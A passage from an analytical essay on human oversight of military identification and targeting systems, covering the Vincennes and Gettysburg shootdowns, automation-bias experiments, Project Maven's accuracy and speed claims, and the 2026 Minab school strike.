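| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
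| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

The Airbus never descended before the missile hit it. Captain William Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The reports of a descent came only in the last 20 to 30 seconds.

### Why the crew reported a descent

Navy medical specialists who advised Fogarty thought stress had caused "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the sailor who reported the descent had decided the aircraft was an attacking F-14 and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor was calling out the falling distances and might have confused them with altitudes.

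Cox gives a different explanation, based on the track's number. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, but another American ship, USS Sides, numbered it 4131. The system kept 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. According to Cox, Rogers then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the recorded data with the crew's recollections and also concluded that a mix-up between two aircraft explained more than stress did.

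The tapes give this theory some support. At 06:52 an operator on Vincennes briefly called up track 4474 and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Airbus was flying at about 380 knots, but crew members remembered 445 or 450. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once and concluded that no track crossover had occurred. That finding does not rule out that somebody used the old number after it had passed to another aircraft.

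However, the timing doesn't fit the theory well. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, and Rogers received correct altitudes until 06:53:45. A mix-up could explain why one operator remembered a descent at 20 to 25 miles, but it doesn't easily explain the repeated reports just before the launch. Several causes may have combined.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis computer. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He believed that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat anyway, because it was unidentified, approaching from a military airfield during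 a battle, and not answering.

The correct altitude was available on the consoles, but the large screens in front of Captain Rogers could not show it. Rogers relied on his senior air-defence officer, who had a console but didn't check it. The officer told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything" because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, saw a steady climb and no fighter radar, and correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He was the one commander nearby whose judgement could have corrected the Vincennes crew, but according to Cox, he kept it to himself because he assumed that their more advanced Aegis radar gave them a better picture.

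According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays but disciplined nobody. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF display follow the selected aircraft.

### Gettysburg: friendly jets without a friendly label

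On Vincennes the computer's track was right and the crew's account of it was wrong. On Gettysburg the equipment itself was unreliable.

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the group was under attack by drones and anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement it had just bombed. Gettysburg's crew mistook F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for Houthi missiles and fired at two of them. The two aviators in one jet ejected before the missile hit and were rescued. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the investigation report that the Navy released in December 2025. Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third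 jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

IFF and Link 16 should have marked the jets as friendly, but both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF equipment had several intermittent faults. It sometimes showed out-of-date signals and sometimes failed to match an aircraft's reply to the ships' shared track. The people on watch didn't know IFF was not working. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

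Other sensors were little help. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead also had faults.

A missing IFF reply means much less when the equipment is faulty. Suppose that one in ten aircraft-like tracks approaching the ship is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. Missiles never reply. If working IFF equipment recognises 99% of the jets, then a track with no reply is a missile with probability

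0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%.

If the equipment recognises only half of the jets, the probability falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

The screen would show "unknown" in both cases, so an operator needs to know the state of the equipment as well as its output. The numbers used here are only illustrative.

Poor preparation made the faults more dangerous. Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Not every unit received the air-defence plan. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of cohesion, joint training and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

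Air Force Times reports that a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile, and that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators mainly blamed Gettysburg's captain, who in their view had lost track of the situation and made the wrong decision given all the information available. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited training.

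The IFF fault extended beyond Gettysburg. One Navy officer told reporters that it was "across the board", and another said that more than $55 million had been spent on Aegis fixes since the incident. Crews unaware of the fault could hardly have learned from experience how far to trust the identification on their screens.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice from a machine, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when there is good reason to follow it. It is seldom clear from an accident which of these errors people made, because stress, training and equipment all changed at once. Experiments can vary the advice and hold the rest constant.

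*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they saw ten aircraft, each for 7 or 10 seconds and with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice.

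The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst. Participants read either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that this was still in progress. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, describing it as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and a harder task raised it by 3.5. Experience with AI had a larger effect. Horowitz and Kahn gave each person one score combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those with a moderate score and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

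Some of the advice was right, however, so switching does not by itself show automation bias. Participants had also got only 53% of their practice answers right, barely better than tossing a coin, so following a well-tested adviser was sensible for many of them. The 16% applies to the extreme end of the scale, where there were few people.

### What changed with military participants

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched about half as often, in 6.5% of cases compared with 11.6%. (The study's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio.)

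| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when testing was still under way | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI make officers less prone to automation bias, though they do not claim to have proved it. The first row of the table offers another explanation, which is that the cadets were much better at the task. When two advisers disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If an AI is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the person, then in a disagreement it is right with probability

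0.8(1 − h) / [0.8(1 − h) + 0.2h],

where h is the person's own accuracy. For someone who is right 52% of the time, this is 79%. For someone who is right 77% of the time, it is 54%. The cadets therefore had much less reason to change their answers, whatever they had learned about AI. The surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and public experience of AI changed a lot in between.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. That is a good habit if the description is true, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. Gettysburg's crew had a similar problem when they believed that their IFF equipment worked.

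Kahn and colleagues examined the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, to look for errors as well as switching. They counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of these trials.

In one account, Vincennes was a real case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official record does not support this. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify a type of aircraft. The system correctly recorded a climb and a civilian code, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Some of them also trusted a machine too much, since the F-14 label came from a misleading IFF display.

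Reliable machines may be the hardest to supervise, because people who have repeatedly seen a tool be right have little reason to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

These experiments provide only limited evidence of how a warship's crew would behave. The cadets were students working alone on a short online survey, without danger or shouting. A watch team has more training and information, but its members influence one another.

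### Is a person in the loop enough?

People made every important decision on both cruisers. On Vincennes, an operator reported the aircraft as an F-14, a senior officer accepted the identification, the captain decided to fire, and an admiral on another ship agreed. Human approval was not a sufficient safeguard. Whether it helps depends on what the person giving it can do before launch.

An aircraft at 380 knots covers ten nautical miles in about 95 seconds, so Rogers gained roughly that much time by not firing at 20 miles. But the false report of a descent came less than 30 seconds before the decision, which left enough time to glance at a console but not to settle an argument with another ship. The officer best placed to check was also handling radio reports about both the air and surface battles. A reviewer therefore needs free attention as well as time, and the key fact must be easy to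 see.

**Independent information.** The admiral who approved the engagement had no usable live data link and could not check what Vincennes told him, so his approval added little protection. Several crew members reported a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. Agreement is weak evidence when it comes from a single source, as when two ship detectors rely on the same false AIS broadcast. Carlson's view from Sides was valuable because it came from a different radar and a different crew. For Gettysburg, the carrier's list of aircraft still in the air could have served the same purpose if the two ships had compared it with the tracks before firing.

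The reviewer also needs to know which sensors are working. A display could show "no reply, IFF faulty" instead of "unknown", so that a missing signal doesn't look like evidence of an enemy.

When an officer on Vincennes called out "possible COMAIR", the captain raised a hand in response and the engagement continued. Carlson had the rank to object but did not. On the night Gettysburg fired, people who noticed the mistake could not get the firing stopped quickly. A safeguard needs someone who is allowed to halt an engagement on reasonable doubt, and a crew that has practised obeying that person.

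Authority also depends on the default when nobody can resolve the doubt. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until somebody proved otherwise, and that "The proof never came." Under that rule, a captain who runs out of time fires. The rule had a real basis, because a captain who waits too long may lose the ship, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the same waters a year earlier. People using software to select targets on land, such as the tools of Project Maven, often have more time, so the default there can be not to strike.

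A navy can measure how well its human checks work by exposing a crew to known errors. Fogarty recommended a version of this in 1988, in which some target drones in live missile exercises would fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers. In an equivalent exercise for Gettysburg, instructors would disable IFF without telling the watch, then count how many friendly aircraft the crew tries to shoot down and measure how long it takes somebody to stop them.

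## Project Maven: recognising objects and combining sources

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The system combines sources for whole regions of the world, whereas the cruisers Vincennes and Gettysburg built their air picture from their own sensors and those of a few nearby ships and aircraft. Officials have published many figures about the Maven system's speed but very few about its accuracy.

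### From drone video to a map for commanders

During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Project Maven, says in another interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran the programme from day to day. Google supplied early algorithms but chose not to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested. Cukor then persuaded Palantir, a data-analysis company, to build a single map display for information from every source.

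That display became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, shaped it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used an algorithm and commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Developers then revised the software every 90 days and tried each version with the troops (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

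Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a function such as transport) was using the platform by March 2026. A Pentagon official told Harper, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September.

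On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own place in the defence budget and end its dependence on temporary funding. Part of Maven had already gained this status at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023, according to a Palantir press release quoted by DefenseScoop. Feinberg's memo also moved the Smart System from that agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*.

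It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In August an official said that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered, and there appears to have been no official announcement since then that it was complete. The system has continued to spread, and Poland signed a contract for it in November (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

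### Marines, ships and drone boats

The Marines were the first service to join the Army's exercises. In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access to the Smart System over one secret network. Since 1 October 2026, all its commands, including the reserves, have been able to give authorised personnel accounts on any network they are allowed to use (Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August. Besides using it for targeting, Marines file their situation reports through a Maven application that replaced a manual process, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

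In Maven's first trials, the team linked its algorithm to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates an object's coordinates and shows its position on a map (Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*). The Navy has since taken part in Scarlet Dragon.

The Pentagon also tried to put Maven's recognition models on drones, including small uncrewed boats, to find Chinese warships, and collected a large set of training images. A video demonstration in 2025 showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But at sea, spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose track of a ship. Manson says that the models were also hard to fit to different companies' drones, and that some companies preferred their own software.

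People involved told Manson that the US would accept more recognition errors at sea than in a city. They imagined a war in which civilian ships had been warned to leave an area and almost every ship still there was hostile. A ship that the detector labelled hostile would then probably be hostile. The argument is much weaker in a busy strait, where most ships are harmless even during a war, and it doesn't address the risk to friendly ships.

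### A labelled box and a person to confirm it

A recognition model draws a rectangle around each object it finds in an image and gives it a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. The Maven Smart System shows these detections in yellow boxes, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

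OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers at a command post agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Video is harder to use than a single picture. When Maven's first models reached an American base in Somalia, they examined each frame separately, so the box marking an object vanished whenever they missed that object in a frame. At 30 frames a second, a model that found the object in 80% of frames would still miss it in about six frames every second. The boxes flickered, and there were too many of them because the models marked everything they recognised. The analysts soon stopped using the models.

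Maven's managers sent someone who knew the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a filled shape, since a filled shape could hide a weapon on the shoulder. Later the model detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen, which won over some sceptics. Smoothing the detection boxes over several frames can reduce flicker but also keep a wrong box on the screen for longer.

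Confirming detections catches only some errors. An analyst who checks the yellow boxes can reject a tractor labelled as a tank, but finding a tank that has no box requires searching the rest of the image.

### What "60% accurate" leaves out

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven date from early 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps (*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*). It did far worse in snow. During the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the models had not been adapted to snow or tanks, and engineers retrained them overnight with new satellite images.

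The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure. CSIS writes that the system's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no measurement of its recognition accuracy. Trajectory Magazine reports that a week after the first combat trials began, accuracy was higher, at about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building. The early models searched drone video, while the later tests used other kinds of images and targets, so the lower figure does not mean that Maven got worse.

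A percentage of this kind is useful only alongside several other facts, most importantly the number of false alarms. A model that finds 60 of 100 tanks and wrongly marks 20 trucks is helpful, while one that finds the same 60 tanks and marks 6,000 trucks may be useless. The summaries of the 2024 test omit the number of false alarms, how many images the testers used, how clear the images were, and whether "correct" meant finding a tank, naming its type or both.

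The figures also do not measure how well people and software work together. Even if they are the shares of tanks found, and the soldier and the software miss tanks independently, the share they find together depends on how the soldier uses the software's boxes.

| Method | Calculation | Share of tanks found |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.60 | 60% |
| Soldier alone | 0.84 | 84% |
| Soldier checks only the software's boxes | 0.60 × 0.84 | 50% |
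| Soldier searches the whole image and also accepts the software's correct finds | 1 − 0.40 × 0.16 | 94% |

In practice a tank under trees is hard for both to detect, so the last two figures would probably be closer to 60% and 84%. Checking only the boxes is still the worst of the four methods for any image a soldier has time to search.

Most images, however, never get that much attention. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. If people can search only 1% of the images, they will find less than 1% of the tanks, even at 84% accuracy. If they instead check the boxes a model draws across all the images, they could find half of the tanks, provided there are few enough false alarms. A model with 60% accuracy can therefore be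 very valuable for triage but still be a poor basis for deciding that an area contains no tanks.

### The Air Force tool that was confidently wrong

In an experimental Air Force program separate from Maven, a recognition model's confidence was wrong as well as its answers. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence officer, described the program in December 2021. Developers had trained the model on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

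According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but had 90% confidence in its answers. Simpson worried more about the false confidence than the errors, and blamed the training data. This is a distribution shift, because a missile launcher has a different outline and different shadows when seen from above than from the side.

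A confidence score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right. The true odds were 1 to 3, so the score overstated them by a factor of 27. Raising the confidence threshold may not help in such a case, because the wrong answers also have high scores.

A small test with known answers would have exposed a problem this large. A tool that is right 90% of the time will get five or fewer answers right out of ten in only about one in 600 such tests, while a tool that is right 25% of the time will do so in 98% of them. But the images for such a test are hard to get. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are harder to obtain than the pictures of pedestrians used to train driverless cars. Developers fill some of the gaps with artificial images, but a test that uses the same artificial images would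 not show whether the model works on real ones.

Users can also notice when a model starts to fail. Probasco reports that soldiers in Scarlet Dragon saw accuracy fall as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. That worked because the operators knew what was in the images and had engineers beside them. A user who sees only a label and a 90% score has no way to notice such a drop.

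### How the system combines sources

The Smart System at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data feeds in 2024. CSIS reports that the number has since grown. The feeds can include drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Before the system existed, analysts moved between separate terminals and sometimes carried printouts from one to another. Cukor has said that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

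The first task is to convert the feeds to a common format. Software can turn both a yellow box in a video and a line in an intercepted message into a record of an object, with a type, a place, a time and a source. The record should keep the uncertainty of the original. If a signals report locates a radio only to within a kilometre, but the map shows it as a point, users will think the location is more precise than it is.

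The software must then decide which records describe the same object. Public descriptions of the Smart System do not cover how it does this, but the problem resembles matching radar echoes to AIS broadcasts. Suppose a drone detects a vehicle at 10:00 and a receiver locates a radio at 10:05, with an error of up to one kilometre. At 60 kilometres an hour, the vehicle could have driven five kilometres by then. The radio could therefore belong to the vehicle if the receiver places it anywhere within six kilometres of the drone's sighting, an area of about 113 square kilometres. If that area contains twenty other vehicles, the match is mostly a guess. A wrong match attaches the radio's identity to the wrong vehicle, much as happened on Vincennes when an IFF reply was attached to the wrong aircraft.

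The results appear on a shared map, where users can switch types of data on and off. Each user's role and security clearance determine what they see. If a user selects a detection as a target, the system can list the aircraft, missiles and artillery within reach and compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. It recommends and ranks the options, and a person chooses one. The user can then send the order and watch the result on the same screen. Since late 2024 the system has also included language models, among them Anthropic's Claude, which a later section covers.

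The system can rank weapons well even when the target is wrong. It may correctly find that one aircraft can arrive in six minutes and another in fifteen, but if the location is mistaken, either would be sent to the wrong place. Reducing the work between detection and strike also gives people fewer chances to notice the mistake. In the process that Manson observed in 2023 and 2024, people had originally acted at six points in the cycle. Computers were replacing them at three, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

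### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between sources means little if they share an origin, as when two ship detectors rely on the same false AIS broadcast. To see how large the resulting error can be, suppose an analyst wants to know whether a covered vehicle is a missile launcher. Among similar vehicles, 1 in 100 is a launcher, so the prior odds (the odds before any report arrives) are 1 to 99.

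A model analysing drone footage then labels the vehicle a launcher. If the model applies this label ten times as often to launchers as to other vehicles, the label multiplies the odds by 10. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. If an independent radio intercept is equally strong evidence, it multiplies the odds by 10 again, giving 100 to 99, or about 50%.

Now suppose an intelligence summary that repeats the drone model's label replaces the intercept as the second report. The summary adds no evidence, so the probability is still 9%. Anyone who treats the two reports as independent will get 50%, and counting further copies the same way makes the error larger.

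| Reports on the map | Probability if all are independent | True probability if all copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |

The general rule is

odds after both reports = prior odds × L₁ × L₂

where L₁ is the strength of the first report and L₂ is the strength of the second given that the first has already arrived. For an exact copy, L₂ is 1. Many pairs of reports fall somewhere in between. Two models trained on the same pictures may both mistake the same kind of fuel truck for a launcher, so the second might only double the odds. The probability would then be about 17%.

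Large organisations can easily duplicate a detection. An analyst may put a drone detection into a written report, an ally may quote the report, and both documents may return to the map through separate feeds. Users might then see three symbols in one place and reasonably assume that they confirm one another. This error can occur even if the software never calculates a probability.

The remedy is to record where each claim began. Manson has heard the argument that the Smart System improves accountability because it tags every piece of data so investigators can trace it. If the tags identify the original observation, software could group all reports from one drone image and show them as one source. It is not publicly known whether the system does this. Manson would like the military to disclose how many sources it uses to corroborate each target, but that number would mean little unless the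 military also disclosed how many were independent.

### Where the speed figures come from

The best-known claim about the system's efficiency comes from Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University. She reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises had matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people and that many considered the most efficient in US military history. She and her colleagues had interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises.

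The claim is plausible for work such as copying coordinates and passing requests up the chain of command, which software does much faster than people. But Probasco studied how the Army developed the system, and did not report how the two cells' performance was measured or give error rates for either. The troops in the exercises were also looking for practice targets, without an enemy trying to deceive them.

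Army leaders also hoped that a unit could make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. That rate would allow 3.6 seconds per decision, or 72 seconds if 20 people worked in parallel.

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that the military used the Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, though the average pace was slower over longer periods.

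| Period | Targets | Average time between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | more than 2,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| First 10 days | about 6,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds |

The second row comes from Terrill, who reports that officials credited Maven with helping to identify and bomb those targets. The third is Manson's recollection of military figures, and the last comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the US had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and attributes the rate to AI in US digital systems. Manson is more cautious about the cause. The number of aircraft and missiles available also limits how many targets a force can hit.

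An average of one target every 86 seconds does not show how long anyone spent approving each one. Military planners list fixed sites long before a war, and may study one for weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the strikes included about 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, where factories are fixed sites. Many teams can also work at once. If 100 teams had shared the first day's 1,000 targets evenly, each would have had about 2.4 hours per target.

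The average can also hide reviews that were much too short. Suppose that planners had prepared 900 of the first 1,000 targets and found the other 100, which the military calls dynamic targets, during the day. These would have appeared once every 14 minutes on average, but a mobile launcher might leave within five minutes, so reviewers would have had less time than that to check it. The Pentagon has not published how many of the first day's targets were dynamic or how long anyone spent reviewing them. Even a long review before the war does not guarantee that a target is still valid, because a site can change after the last check, as the next section shows with the strike on a school in Minab.

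GZERO Media (2026) gives a different measure of speed, citing Manson as saying that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, or one every 17 seconds. A processed target is not necessarily struck, since an analyst may dismiss it. The match between the earlier figure of 1,000 and the number of strikes on the first day in Iran is therefore no evidence that the system chose all of those targets.

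### Can checking keep up?

A system like this could plausibly make strikes more accurate. It can show analysts images that nobody would otherwise have examined, and put civilian sites and friendly forces on the same map as a possible target. It also removes some of the manual copying that leads to mistakes. Manson describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan that hit American troops because a targeting device had lost power and, when turned back on, gave its own location instead of the enemy's. Software that compares a target's coordinates with the known positions of friendly troops could catch such an error before anyone fires.

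Automated checks could protect civilians in a similar way. Some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This would be a good use of a fast but fallible tool, because a false alarm would take up only a few minutes of an analyst's time. CSIS says that the Smart System can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it does not compare error rates before and after the system's introduction.

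Critics argue that the number of targets has grown faster than the capacity to check them. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House told the newspaper The National, as quoted by Klare, that approval could become "a mere formality" if people rely only on the machine. Manson warns that the process is now so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* blames an obsession with operating tempo, exemplified by the goal of 1,000 targets an hour.

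Meanwhile, fewer people are working to prevent and investigate civilian harm. Air Force Times reports that the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and reduced Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. According to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the Army is developing a standard eight-hour course for operators because units are receiving the system so quickly. A course that short may teach operators the controls, but it is unlikely to teach them when a recognition model fails.

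Both sides could be right, because one argument is about the rate of errors and the other is largely about their number. For example, a force that strikes 100 targets a day and is wrong about 2% of them makes two mistakes a day. If better software halves the error rate to 1% but raises the pace to 1,000 targets a day, the force will make ten. To keep the total at two, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2%. A faster campaign might end the war sooner and prevent some later mistakes, but that depends on strategy as well as targeting. Manson notes that the US had struck thousands of targets in Iran by April without achieving its stated aims.

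The military could publish evidence without revealing any targets, starting with the share of proposed targets that reviewers reject and the time they spend on each proposal. A low rejection rate could mean either that the proposals were excellent or that reviewers were not really checking them. Exercises with planted errors, like those suggested above for warship crews, would help to show which. The errors might include a clinic labelled as a command post, or one drone report copied into three feeds.

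## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been a school for about ten years, but the official US target database still listed it as part of the base.

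Nobody has shown that a machine-learning model misidentified the school. The error began with an old database entry, and several checks failed to catch it. According to press accounts of the military's inquiry, some staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag old data, and its maker says this was not its responsibility. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's report, so most public information about the military's decisions comes from unnamed officials.

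### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press reconstructed the day from videos, satellite images and interviews. Hundreds of pupils were probably in the building when staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40. Teachers telephoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, and satellite images from about 15 minutes earlier show no damage, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. A father who was waiting at the door told the newspaper he had arrived at about 11:20, so the exact time is uncertain.

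The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, describes three missiles and reports that the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils. AP could not verify how many missiles hit the school. If there was a pause between missiles, somebody may have had a chance to call off the later ones.

Counts of the dead vary. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to Reuters (2026), while Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168. Iranian officials have also put the toll at 175 or more, and Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182, according to Cohen, Bordeaux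 and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has the best-documented count. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. If Airwars is right, 168 is close to the total death toll, and the number of children killed was lower.

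There is strong evidence that the missile was American. A verified video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base that day, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. Within two weeks a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible, according to unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The US has not formally accepted responsibility.

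### How the school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has a number and an agency that is supposed to keep its entry up to date. The main version, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

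| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
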